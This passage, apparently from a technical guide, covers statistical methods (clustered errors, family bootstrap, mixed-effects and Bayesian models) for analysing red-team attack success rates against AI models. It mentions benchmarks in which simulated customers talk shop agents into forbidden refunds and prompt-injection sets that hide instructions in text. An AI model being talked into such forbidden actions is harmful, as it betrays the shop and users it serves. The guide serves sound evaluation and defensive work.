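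Repeated runs of one script form a group as well. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a reference refusal. From those four cases, one can calculate an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The share of responses is closer to what users experience, but one can't calculate an interval for it because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal.

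### The clustered standard error

Miller's clustered standard error makes the same correction without requiring families of equal size or a separate estimate of ρ. Write *s* for the score on script *i* in family *c*, and s̄ for the average of all *n* scores. The squared standard error is the naive one plus a term for pairs of scripts in the same family:

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − s̄)(*s*ⱼ − s̄),

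where the sum runs over every pair of different scripts *i* and *j* that share a family, counted in both orders. If scripts in a family tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

To compare two models, Miller replaces each score with the difference between the models' scores on that script. Each family's total is the sum of its scripts' differences after subtracting the average difference across all scripts from each. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared family totals, divided by *n*. In the example, families 1 to 4 each have a total of 4 − 5 × 0.12 = 3.4, family 5 has −4.6, and each of the other fifteen has −0.6. The squares sum to 72.8, so the standard error is √72.8/100, or 8.5 points, which matches the family bootstrap.

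The correction can be large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Grouping questions makes a large difference only when the results within each group resemble one another.

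### Intervals that fail in small samples

Turning these standard errors into intervals relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Miller's benchmarks have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on far fewer. They drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured the coverage of each type of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate.

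With independent questions, the normal-theory interval contained the true rate less often than its nominal level at every sample size tested. At 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had adequate coverage even in the smallest samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, never has less than nominal coverage but is wider than necessary.

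The Wilson interval for an observed rate *p* is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. It works roughly as though there were four extra results, two successes and two failures, which pull the estimate towards 50%. For A's 30 successes in 100, it runs from 22% to 40%. But the formula assumes independent scripts, so it cures the small-sample problem and leaves the family problem in place. With families as the unit, a *t* interval for A's rate runs from about 10% to 50%.

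Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions too. Neither the naive nor the clustered normal-theory interval had the right coverage in small samples. The only method that did was a Bayesian model of the groups. It assumes that each group has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the model's overall rate θ:

group rate ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)).

The parameter *d* controls how alike the groups are, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*). In the example, A's results have an intraclass correlation of about 0.77, so *d* is about 0.3. When *d* is this low, most families either nearly always work or nearly always fail. In another simulation, two models answered the same independent questions, and again only the Bayesian intervals had adequate coverage in small samples.

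These comparisons favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulated data came from the kinds of distribution those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried priors that didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals did less well, but generally no worse than the normal-theory ones. A bigger limitation for red-teaming is that their grouped model handles only one language model at a time, and their paired model assumes independent questions. The example needs an analysis that handles grouping and pairing together, which a mixed-effects model with a random effect for each family can do.

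### Too few families

The family bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only 20 families to resample. It slightly understates the variation between families because it measures variation around the average of those 20 instead of the unknown true average. With *G* families, this shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((*G* − 1)/*G*), which is why the bootstrap gave 8.5 points and the ordinary formula 8.8. Percentile intervals also ignore the uncertainty in the standard error, unlike intervals based on the *t* distribution. Correcting for both widens a normal-theory interval by about 10% with 20 families, 22% with ten and 58% with five.

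Simulations confirm that 95% intervals based on few independent groups can cover the true value less than 95% of the time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical work, has only 15 cases. In simulations based on its results, the 95% percentile interval from resampling whole cases covered the true rate 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. A *t* interval, with degrees of freedom one less than the number of cases, covered it 93% to 95% of the time. Even with 40 groups, a bootstrap based on the normal distribution in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) gave simultaneous intervals that were all correct in only 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations, against a target of 95%. Scaling by the *t* distribution raised this to between 93.8% and 95.2%.

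Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts grouped by author and found that formula-based intervals need both the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom. An evaluator who uses 25 as the sample size but keeps the multiplier of 1.96 has made only the first correction. Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples groups and then resamples items within each group. Its intervals were more accurate than those of the plain version when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but too wide when each had written only a few. In the example, the hierarchical bootstrap would raise the standard error from 8.5 to 8.8 points.

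Econometricians, who often have data from only a few dozen states or firms, have developed other remedies. One of these, the jackknife, leaves out one family at a time and measures how far the estimate moves. Without family 1, the gap in the example falls to 8.4 points, and without family 5 it rises to 16.8. Combining all 20 changes gives a standard error of 8.8 points. The jackknife improves on the ordinary formula only when families differ in size. In the simulations of *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), tests with jackknife standard errors produced far fewer false positives than tests with the usual clustered standard errors, even when group sizes differed widely.

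The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family in the sample and randomly flips the signs of family-level deviations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that *G* families allow only 2^*G* patterns of flips, or about a million for twenty families. Only five of the twenty families in the example show a difference between the models. When the hypothesis is that the models don't differ, flipping a difference of zero changes nothing, so only 2⁵ = 32 patterns matter. The resulting p-value is 0.375, the same as the sign test's. The guide recommends using six possible weights instead of two, which provides many more patterns but doesn't add informative families.

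The percentile bootstrap can mislead when every family that separates the models favours the same one. Suppose family 5 had never worked against B, so that all four families that separated the models counted against A. The gap would be 16 points and the percentile interval would run from 4 to 32. No resample could show B as the more vulnerable model, because no family worked more often against B. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats the bootstrap's bound at zero in such one-sided cases as an artefact and reports a different interval. The *t* interval would run from about 1 to 31, so it is not much help either. A sign test on four families against none gives p = 0.125. When methods disagree like this, the counts of four and none are more informative than any of the intervals.

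### What grouping does to a real benchmark

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals computed both ways. The benchmark tests AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated shop. A simulated customer tries to talk the agent into breaking the shop's policy, such as by sending a refund to an unapproved destination. The customer adapts to the agent's replies, so the attacks are not fixed scripts, but they still come in families. The team wrote 17 attacks by hand, and software then made eight more instances of each by changing names, orders and account details, for a total of 153.

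The team counted an attack as successful if the agent took a forbidden action or failed to reach the approved outcome. Success rates by family, averaged over six models, ranged from 0% to 93%. Treating the nine instances of each family as independent gives a 95% interval of 7 to 8 percentage points on either side of a single model's rate. Resampling whole families instead widens it to about 18 points on either side. This implies a design effect between 5 and 7, so the 153 attacks carry about as much information as 23 to 30 independent ones.

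The wider intervals affect some of the paper's main comparisons. The new attacks succeeded 14.1 points more often than the strongest of four older methods, but the interval by family runs from −0.2 to 29.2. They beat the other three methods by 18 to 19 points, with intervals that exclude zero. One of the two defences tested lowered the average success rate by 8.4 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 18.1. These are percentile intervals from only 17 families, so they are probably too narrow. A *t* correction would widen them by about a tenth, probably enough for that defence's interval to include zero.

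More runs would not have reduced the uncertainty about a model's success rate much, because nearly all of it comes from having only 17 attack ideas. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran part of the benchmark three times on two of the models, the overall success rates had standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.6 points.

### Deciding what counts as a family

All of these calculations take the families as given, so someone must first decide which scripts belong together. A useful test is whether a single cause could change several results at once. If one fix to the model would probably stop several scripts, they belong in the same family.

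*Ajar* (2026), a benchmark for defences that limit what an AI agent may do, applies this reasoning. It has 97 tasks with several tests each. For most of the defences, software writes one access policy per task, and every test of that task depends on it. One mistake in the policy can affect several tests, so the bootstrap resamples whole tasks. The resulting intervals for the four defences that ran with two different deciding models all overlap. This doesn't prove that the defences are equally good, because they faced the same tasks and an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower.

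There are often two sensible ways to group prompts. In the MLCommons benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe, the prompts form 11 families by technique or 264 by request. Prompts that differ in technique may still succeed together because they share a request the model handles badly, so neither grouping captures all the dependence. If the claim is about new techniques, the sample size is 11, however many requests each technique is combined with.

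The result also depends on how finely the scripts are grouped. Suppose families 1 to 4 in the example turned out to be four versions of one idea. One family would then count against each model, and the only remaining evidence of a difference would be the larger number of scripts in A's family. But merging scripts into only four or five very broad families leaves almost no basis for estimating variation. It is safest to fix the grouping before seeing any results, since the choice can change p from 0.012 to 0.375. If two groupings seem equally reasonable, evaluators can report the interval under both.

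### Inferring families from the text

Many benchmarks come without family labels. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) infers them from the prompts' wording. A separate model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups prompts whose embeddings are close. The number of groups isn't known in advance, so the method considers different possibilities and gives more weight to those that explain the results better. It assumes that every prompt in a group has the same probability of success.

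The team applied this to four sets of attacks from the scanner Garak and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models from before 2025, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Counting each group as one independent sample, they found that the usual approach overstates the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

That range assumes that similarly worded prompts work equally well. If they do, running a second prompt from a group is equivalent to running the first one again. If prompts in a group differ in how well they work, each one adds some evidence, and the number of groups understates the total.

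The assumption has some support. Using the groups to predict results on prompts left out of the fitting reduced the average error by 4% to 73%, so wording does help predict success, but how much it helps varies greatly between sets. On the set that hides instructions in text for translation, the error for Mamba fell only from 22.5 to 21.7, and groups labelled by people reduced it only to 18.9. On another set, which concerns terminal control codes, groups based on simple word counts predicted better than the human labels did. Llewellyn and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid groups may not suit prompts whose independence is unclear, and they suggest extending the method to let success rates vary within a group.

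Other experiments show more directly that small changes in presentation can matter. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants protect users from scams, using 300 written conversations about renting a home. Within each of 20 scenario families, the underlying flaw (four kinds of scam and one legitimate version) varies separately from the wording, which ranges from openly suspicious to reassuring. The wording affected some models more than others, so two versions of the same scam can be equivalent for one model but not for another. Conversely, a scam and its legitimate counterpart share a property, an organisation and an application process, so their texts may be very similar even though the right response is different.

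In TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues built a second set of attacks from the same 17 ideas, in which the customer first completes an unrelated, harmless task. An attack that seeks credit for a promotion after the purchase succeeded 7% of the time on its own and 91% of the time after a harmless task. The success rate of the expired-return attack barely changed, from 48% to 46%. Software also rewrote the personas and records, so the harmless task wasn't the only change. But attacks with the same core idea don't always have similar chances of success.

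The assumption can be checked directly if each script is run repeatedly. If every script in a group has an 80% chance of success, each should average 20 successes in 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 2. A script that succeeds only ten times doesn't belong in that group, whatever its wording. The example can't be checked this way because it has only one run per script.

Llewellyn and colleagues' corrected rates also estimate something different from the usual average, because they weight each group equally, however many prompts it contains. On the terminal-code attacks, the plain average success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The corrected rates were 26% and 24% when the prompts were grouped by embeddings, and 20% and 23% when they were grouped by human labels, which reverses the order. The corrected intervals are surprisingly narrow, given that the method counts fewer independent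 samples. Mamba's runs from 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40% uncorrected. The corrected intervals are narrower because they describe the average over the groups in this set and leave out the uncertainty about which groups the set happens to contain, so they can support a claim about these groups but not about new ones.

For a claim about new families, evaluators can use embeddings to propose groups and then apply the family bootstrap or a *t* interval to them. Both methods require the groups to be independent of one another, but scripts within a group can have different success probabilities. Embeddings can't guarantee independence, because two role-play scenarios with no vocabulary in common may exploit the same weakness in the model. Evaluators are more likely to notice this by reading the scripts than by measuring textual similarity.

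## Comparing models with mixed-effects models

Evaluators who resample families answer one question about one pair of AI models at a time. A mixed-effects model is a regression that includes all the AI models, families and scripts at once and estimates how much each contributes to the results. It can handle eight AI models, or families of unequal size, without new formulas. To support a claim about new families, the regression needs more than a random effect for each family. It also needs a term for how much the gap between two AI models varies from one family to the next, which is easy to leave out.

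### The regression, term by term

A regression on success rates themselves can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by using log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which are 0 when *p* is 50%, about −2.2 when it is 10%, and have no upper or lower limit. For script *i* in family *f*, replayed against AI model *j*,

log-odds of success = β(*j*) + *u*(*f*) + *w*(*i*) + *v*(*f*, *j*).

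- β(*j*) is the AI model's overall vulnerability. It is a fixed effect, because the claim is about these particular models.
- *u*(*f*) is how well the family works against AI models in general.
- *w*(*i*) is how much better or worse the script works than the rest of its family.
- *v*(*f*, *j*) is how much better or worse the family works against this AI model than the other terms would predict.

The last three are random effects. The regression treats each as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its variance. With only β and *w*, the regression would be a form of the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory.

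In the programming language R, with the package lme4, an evaluator would type:

```
glmer(success ~ 0 + model + (1 | attack_family) +
      (1 | attack_family:script) + (1 | attack_family:model),
      data = results, family = binomial)
```

Here `0 + model` gives each AI model its own β, and each bracket adds one random effect. The argument `family = binomial` specifies that each outcome is a success or a failure, and is unrelated to attack families. If each script gets several runs against each AI model, the formula needs one more bracket, `(1 | attack_family:script:model)`, to account for scripts that work unusually well against one AI model. With only one run per script and AI model, that effect is indistinguishable from the randomness of the run.

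The variances are easiest to read in a linear version of the regression, which uses the raw zeros and ones and so gives effects in percentage points. For the example of models A and B, with 20 families of five scripts, the estimates are:

| Source of variation | What a large value would mean | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Some ideas work much better than others against both models | 0.080 | 28 |
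| Script within family | Scripts that share an idea differ in strength | 0.010 | 10 |
| Model by family | The two models are weak against different ideas | 0.072 | 27 |
| Residual | Chance, and the fit between one script and one model | 0.025 | 16 |

The model-by-family variation is almost as large as the variation between families, so how well an idea works in general is a poor predictor of which of the two models it will break.

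Such a breakdown can be informative even when the goal isn't to rank models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied logistic mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but NIST reports that the variation had different sources. On questions about small tables, the models gave consistent results for each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. A red-team benchmark needs more scripts if its results follow the first pattern, and more runs of each script if they follow the second.

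### What cancels when two models face the same scripts

Subtract B's log-odds from A's for the same script:

[β(A) + *u*(*f*) + *w*(*i*) + *v*(*f*, A)] − [β(B) + *u*(*f*) + *w*(*i*) + *v*(*f*, B)]
= β(A) − β(B) + *v*(*f*, A) − *v*(*f*, B).

The family effect and the script effect cancel when we subtract one model's result from the other's, as in a paired comparison, because both models faced the same family and the same script. Variation in *u* or *w*, however large, therefore doesn't make the gap between A and B less certain.

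In the linear version, write ω² for the model-by-family variance and σ² for the residual variance. With *G* families of *m* scripts each, the variance of the estimated gap is

2ω²/*G* + 2σ²/(*Gm*).

In the example, the variance is 2 × 0.072/20 + 2 × 0.025/100 = 0.0077, which gives a standard error of 8.8 points, the same as the paired calculation with families as the unit. The first term makes up 93% of the variance. It drops out if the claim is limited to these 20 families, which leaves a standard error of 2.2 points.

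Without *v*, the regression no longer allows for grouping, even though it still has a random effect for every family, because both of its random effects cancel. The variation from *v* moves into the residual, raising its variance to 0.094, and the formula treats it as 100 independent errors. The standard error becomes √(2 × 0.094/100), or 4.3 points, the same as the earlier script-level figure. If the right figure for new families is 8.8 points, a test that uses 4.3 would find a significant difference between two equally vulnerable models about a third of the time.

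With two models, an evaluator can get the right answer more simply by subtracting B's result from A's on each script and fitting `difference ~ 1 + (1 | attack_family)`. A family effect on the differences is model-by-family variation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used this kind of regression to study whether a language model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation sway its next one. Each observation was a shift from the model's usual verdict on that item, so the item effect measured how much the shift varied between items. Items accounted for only 6.6% of the variance, but because there were just 63 items with about 133 observations each, Temkit estimated that the 8,387 observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

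### The lesson from experiments on words

Psychologists who study language also ran into this problem. They tested many people on a few words and then made claims about words in general, but their statistics allowed only for differences between people. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that an analysis that treats the chosen words as fixed can't support a claim about other words. In 1976 Forster and Dickinson reported simulations, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, in which the usual tests could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also found Clark's remedy too cautious when words, or people's responses to the experimental treatment, varied little.

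Mixed-effects models later replaced these methods. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) showed that Clark's argument requires more than a random effect for each person and each word, which some researchers had thought was enough. The paper distinguishes random intercepts, which let a word be easy or hard overall, from random slopes, which let the effect of the experimental condition differ from word to word. In red-teaming, the AI models correspond to the conditions and the scripts to the words, so the model-by-family term is a random slope.

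Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 items. Every item appeared in both conditions, and the conditions had no average effect. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, regressions with only random intercepts found a significant effect in 44% of experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. Regressions with all the random slopes that the design allowed found one in about 6% to 7%. The intercept-only regressions did worse with more items, presumably because the extra items shrank the calculated error while the variation between people's responses to the condition stayed the same. The simulated slope variance was large, on average equal to the residual variance, so these false-positive rates are near the high end for psychology. In the example of models A and B, however, the slope variance is even larger, at almost three times the residual variance.

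Barr and colleagues recommend including a random slope in the regression, without first testing whether it is needed, whenever the design has more than one observation for each combination of a unit and a condition. The example has five scripts for each combination of family and AI model, so under this rule the regression must include the model-by-family term.

### How many terms the data can support

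In *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), Bates, Kliegl and colleagues responded to their advice to keep the random effects "maximal", arguing that many experiments can't support all the variances and correlations in a maximal regression. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three experimental factors, for which the maximal regression had 72 variance and correlation parameters. The software took 39,004 iterations and returned estimates that looked reasonable, but a closer check showed that several combinations of the random effects had no variation. Bates and colleagues reduced the regression to three random effects without a significant loss of fit. The extra terms were unnecessary in this case but did no damage, because every version led to the same conclusions about the experimental factors.

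*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) uses simulations to show that maximal regressions can miss real effects noticeably more often than simpler regressions chosen to suit the data, which better balance false positives against missed effects. Barr and colleagues had found little loss of power from maximal regressions in their own simulations. They also warned about using the data to choose a regression, because in a small study a test for a random slope will often miss one that exists.

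This dispute matters less for comparing AI models than it might seem, because both sides want a random slope for the effect under test. Bates and colleagues call that slope essential and object only to the many additional terms. An evaluator can follow both arguments by keeping the model-by-family variance regardless of any test result and including fewer correlations.

The formula above uses one model-by-family variance for all the AI models. The fuller alternative, `(0 + model | attack_family)`, gives each AI model its own variance and each pair its own correlation, which for eight models means 36 parameters. Bates and colleagues thought it optimistic to estimate 36 such parameters from 56 people, and a small benchmark may have only 20 attack families. However, a single variance implies that every pair of AI models is equally similar in its weaknesses. Two versions of one developer's model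 probably share more weaknesses than two unrelated models do, so the calculated error would be too large for the related pair and too small for the unrelated pair. When a particular pair matters, the result is worth checking against a regression on that pair's differences alone.

### Six models and fifteen pairs

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used mixed-effects models to compare six small open AI models at once, based on their answers to 1,497 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%, so the models' ranking was uncertain.

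Comparing six models in pairs takes 15 tests, and each test adds a chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs, on 400 questions. With each pair tested at the 5% level, 19% of simulations showed a statistically significant difference in at least one pair. This is less than the 26% expected from six independent tests, because tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, lowered the rate to 4%. A single overall test of whether the models differ gave a false positive in 5% of simulations.

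On the real data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed-effects regression. The third narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034, a difference too small to matter much.

This kind of correction depends on accurate standard errors. Unlike the simulated questions in the false-positive test, attack scripts aren't independent of one another. The paper's regression has an effect for each AI model, a random effect for each subject and a random effect for each question within a subject. The paper claims that this accounts for the dependence because, for two models, the regression recovers both the paired standard error and the clustered one that Miller proposed, including the clustered version for a difference between models.

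The claim holds for the paired standard error but fails for the clustered standard error of a difference. Mandujano Reyes's derivation considers one model's answers to two questions in the same subject. These answers share the subject effect, so their covariance is positive, and adding up such covariances reproduces the extra term in Miller's formula for a single model's score. In a difference between two models, the subject effect cancels. The covariance of two differences from the same subject is then zero by assumption, regardless of the data, and the extra term disappears. The paper's figures are consistent with this, since the regression gives a standard error of 0.0130 for the gap between two models and the paired formula that ignores subjects gives 0.0128. Mandujano Reyes observes that a random effect for subjects contributes little to comparisons between models, but still recommends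 the regression for clustered questions.

The remedy is to add the term `(1 | category:model)`, which lets a model be better at law than you would expect from its overall score. None of the five procedures in the paper includes this term or clusters the paired differences, so it is unclear whether the three surviving differences would hold for new subjects.

When families are the unit of evidence, corrections for multiple comparisons become very demanding. A leaderboard of eight models has 28 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0018. Even if every family that separates two models counts against the same one, a sign test needs at least 11 such families to reach this threshold, compared with six for a single pair. A benchmark with 20 families will therefore rarely support a complete ranking, but it might well support one comparison chosen in advance, such as a new version of a model against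 the old one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends settling the plan for multiple comparisons before collecting data, and reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlations with the results.

### Partial pooling

A regression with random effects also changes the estimates for individual families. Suppose four of the five scripts in a family worked against model A, but only 30% of scripts worked against it over the whole benchmark. Those five results alone would put the success rate against A for that family at 80%. The regression gives an estimate between 30% and 80%, which is called partial pooling. The estimate is closer to 30% when the family has fewer scripts or when families differ less from one another.

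The table shows the most probable success rate for two families, assuming an overall rate of 30% and different spreads between families. The spread is a standard deviation in log-odds.

| Assumed spread | Four of five scripts worked | None of five worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 71% | 8% |
| No pooling | 80% | 0% |

In the estimate for one family, the weight on its own five results, relative to the other 95, rises from almost nothing when families hardly differ to most of the total when they differ a lot. The regression uses the results from all the families to estimate how much they differ, so one family's results affect the estimate for another.

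*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this kind of analysis, built at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The framework is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes how plausible each value is before the results come in, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. An evaluator can use the posterior to find the probability that A is more vulnerable than B, or that the gap exceeds five points. The framework is meant especially for small data sets, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

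Luettgau and colleagues first demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The overall HiBayES estimate was midway between the two domain estimates. Luettgau and colleagues present this as correcting an overestimate, but it also estimates a different quantity, in which each domain counts equally. A regression cannot determine whether attack families should be weighted equally.

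### What the prior contributes

In that demonstration, the prior for the spread between domains was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, which put about 95% of its weight on spreads below 0.2 in log-odds. The two domains were 1.8 apart. Because each domain had thousands of answers, the data outweighed the prior, and the estimates for each domain stayed close to the raw rates.

A hundred attack scripts wouldn't outweigh this prior. It gives a model-by-family spread of 1 a density about *e*⁵⁰ times lower than a spread near zero, and results in which only 20 scripts separate the models could hardly overturn that. The regression would include the right term but estimate a spread close to zero, so it would give nearly the same narrow interval as a regression without the term. Anyone who borrows the code should change this prior first. A half-normal with a scale of 1 or 2 allows for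 the differences between families that red-team benchmarks show.

Flat priors can also shift estimates. Llewellyn and colleagues gave each group of prompts a success rate with a uniform prior between 0% and 100%. They found their results robust to diffuse priors on the number of groups. But their table shows that when every prompt formed its own group, the uniform prior raised the estimate for both AI models from a raw success rate of 4% to 7% on one set of attacks, even with 25 runs per prompt. With five results in a family and no successes, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 14%.

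Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that a stated prior can be criticized, and they recommend simulating data from the priors to check that the results are sensible. For a small benchmark, it is also worth fitting the regression under two or three defensible priors for the model-by-family spread and publishing the gap between models under each. If the sign of the gap is clear under one prior but doubtful under another, the data are not enough to determine which model is more vulnerable.

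Under the framework's rule for reading 95% intervals, two models differ if their intervals don't overlap, and they perform equivalently if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The second part is wrong as a general rule. Suppose 3 of 10 scripts worked against one model and 500 of 1,000 against another. The first model's interval runs from about 11% to 60% and contains the whole of the second's, which runs from 47% to 53%. The models may still differ, but ten scripts are too few to tell. To support a claim of equivalence, an evaluator should compute the posterior distribution of the difference between the models and check that nearly all of it lies within a margin fixed beforehand.

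The other claim, that a single regression makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, can be roughly right when partial pooling applies to the quantities being compared. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for instance, compares full evaluations with shortened ones in several settings and uses a hierarchical model to pull the results towards a common value, which makes extreme results less likely to stand out by chance. But pooling across families doesn't pull the AI models' estimates towards one another. If each AI model has its own β with a wide prior, the 28 pairwise comparisons on a leaderboard of eight don't get this protection. Treating the β's as draws from a common distribution would provide some, but it requires assuming that nothing known beforehand distinguishes the models.

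*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a package for small evaluations that uses conventional rather than Bayesian intervals. The paper acknowledges, however, that Bayesian methods suit small samples better and give the kind of probabilities that practitioners already read into confidence intervals.

### Fits that collapse to zero variance

Software estimates the model-by-family variance by comparing how much the gap between models varies across families with how much it would vary from chance variation within families alone. If the observed variation is smaller than chance would produce, the best estimate would be negative. Variances can't be negative, so the software returns zero, usually with a "singular fit" warning. The model-by-family term then has no effect, even though it is still in the formula.

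Variance estimates of zero are common when there are few families. Suppose the differences between A and B have a true intraclass correlation of 0.1 and follow a normal distribution. With five families of five scripts, the estimate will be zero about 36% of the time. With 20 families, it will be zero about 14% of the time. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the variance is zero. Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem in a simulation with clustered questions, where the regression estimated both variances as zero and detected no clustering, and returned to Miller's formula for that part of the study.

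A wrong formula can also make a variance estimate collapse to zero. In the example, omitting *v* from the regression inflates the residual so much that scripts in the same family differ less than the residual alone would predict. The software would set the script variance to zero and merge the two sources of error, and the standard error would fall from 4.3 points to 3.8. A singular fit can thus be a sign that the regression lacks a term, and in that case deleting the term with zero variance would be the wrong response.

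Sometimes the fitting procedure fails to converge. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) describes a speech perception study in which lme4 couldn't fit the intended logistic regression with any of the available optimisers until the researchers removed every random effect except one intercept. A Bayesian fit converged with all the terms and showed some variation in each, so the simplified regression had left out real structure. Bates and colleagues, however, report that in their experience such failures usually occur because the regression is too complex for the data, and that a Bayesian fit with weak priors doesn't fix this. They can both be right, because a Bayesian fit will usually return an answer, but where the data contain little information about a variance, that answer will mostly reflect the prior.

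Attack results are prone to this trouble because many families are all successes or all failures. In 12 of the 20 families in the example, no attack worked against either model. A rate of 0% corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, and only the assumption of a normal distribution, or a prior, keeps the estimates finite. To check their Bayesian fit, Luettgau and colleagues run four separate simulations, called chains, and confirm that the chains agree and that few or none of their steps diverge numerically. These checks show whether the calculation worked, but a regression with the wrong terms can still pass them.

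When the estimated model-by-family variance is close to zero or depends heavily on the prior, a *t* interval on the family differences is a sound fallback for comparing two models, because it does not require a separate estimate of that variance.

### From log-odds to percentage points

The logistic regression gives the gap between A and B in log-odds, but readers want it in percentage points. The conversion depends on how often a script works. If a script works 50% of the time on the more vulnerable model, a gap of 1 in log-odds means it works 27% of the time on the other, a difference of 23 percentage points. If it works 5% of the time on the more vulnerable model, the same gap means it works 2% of the time on the other, a difference of 3 points.

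Two families can show the same gap in log-odds but very different gaps in percentage points. The linear version counts this difference as model-by-family variation, while the logistic version doesn't. Both are valid, but log-odds are better for judging whether one model is consistently harder to break at every level of attack strength, and percentage points are better for estimating how many attacks will get through.

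A second mistake in the conversion is to treat the logistic function of β(A) as A's average success rate. It gives the success rate of a typical script in a typical family, which can be far from the average. Suppose β is −3 for A and −4 for B, and the random effects together have a standard deviation of 3. A typical script then works 4.7% of the time against A and 1.8% against B. The average success rates over all scripts are about 19% and 13%, because a minority of strong scripts accounts for most of the successes. The gap between the models is about 3 points for a typical script and about 7 points (before rounding) for the average over all scripts.

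An attack success rate estimates an average probability across families and scripts. To estimate the difference in this average between A and B from the regression, an evaluator simulates many new families and scripts from the estimated distributions, converts each one's log-odds to a probability for each model, and averages the differences. In a Bayesian analysis, repeating this for every draw from the posterior gives an interval in percentage points that includes the uncertainty about the variances. The result depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, especially in the upper tail, where the strong scripts are. NIST's logistic mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but NIST notes that this was only because of additional assumptions. If the simulated average for the tested models is far from their observed success rate, the regression's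 assumptions are the first thing to question.

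## Measuring attack difficulty with item response theory

In the mixed-effects regression, a script's strength cancels out when two AI models face the same script. Item response theory, the statistics behind exams such as the GRE, estimates that strength. It places each script's difficulty and each AI model's resistance on the same scale. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can work out which scripts help to tell two AI models apart and which add almost nothing. But estimating the difficulties requires results from many AI models, which an evaluator comparing only two doesn't have.

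### The Rasch model

Keep only two terms of the earlier regression, the AI model's vulnerability β and the script's strength *w*. The log-odds that the script succeeds are then β + *w*. Item response theory scores the opposite outcome, because withstanding an attack counts as the correct answer. Reversing the signs, and writing θ = −β for resistance and *b* = *w* for difficulty, gives

log-odds of withstanding = θ − *b*,

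or, as a probability,

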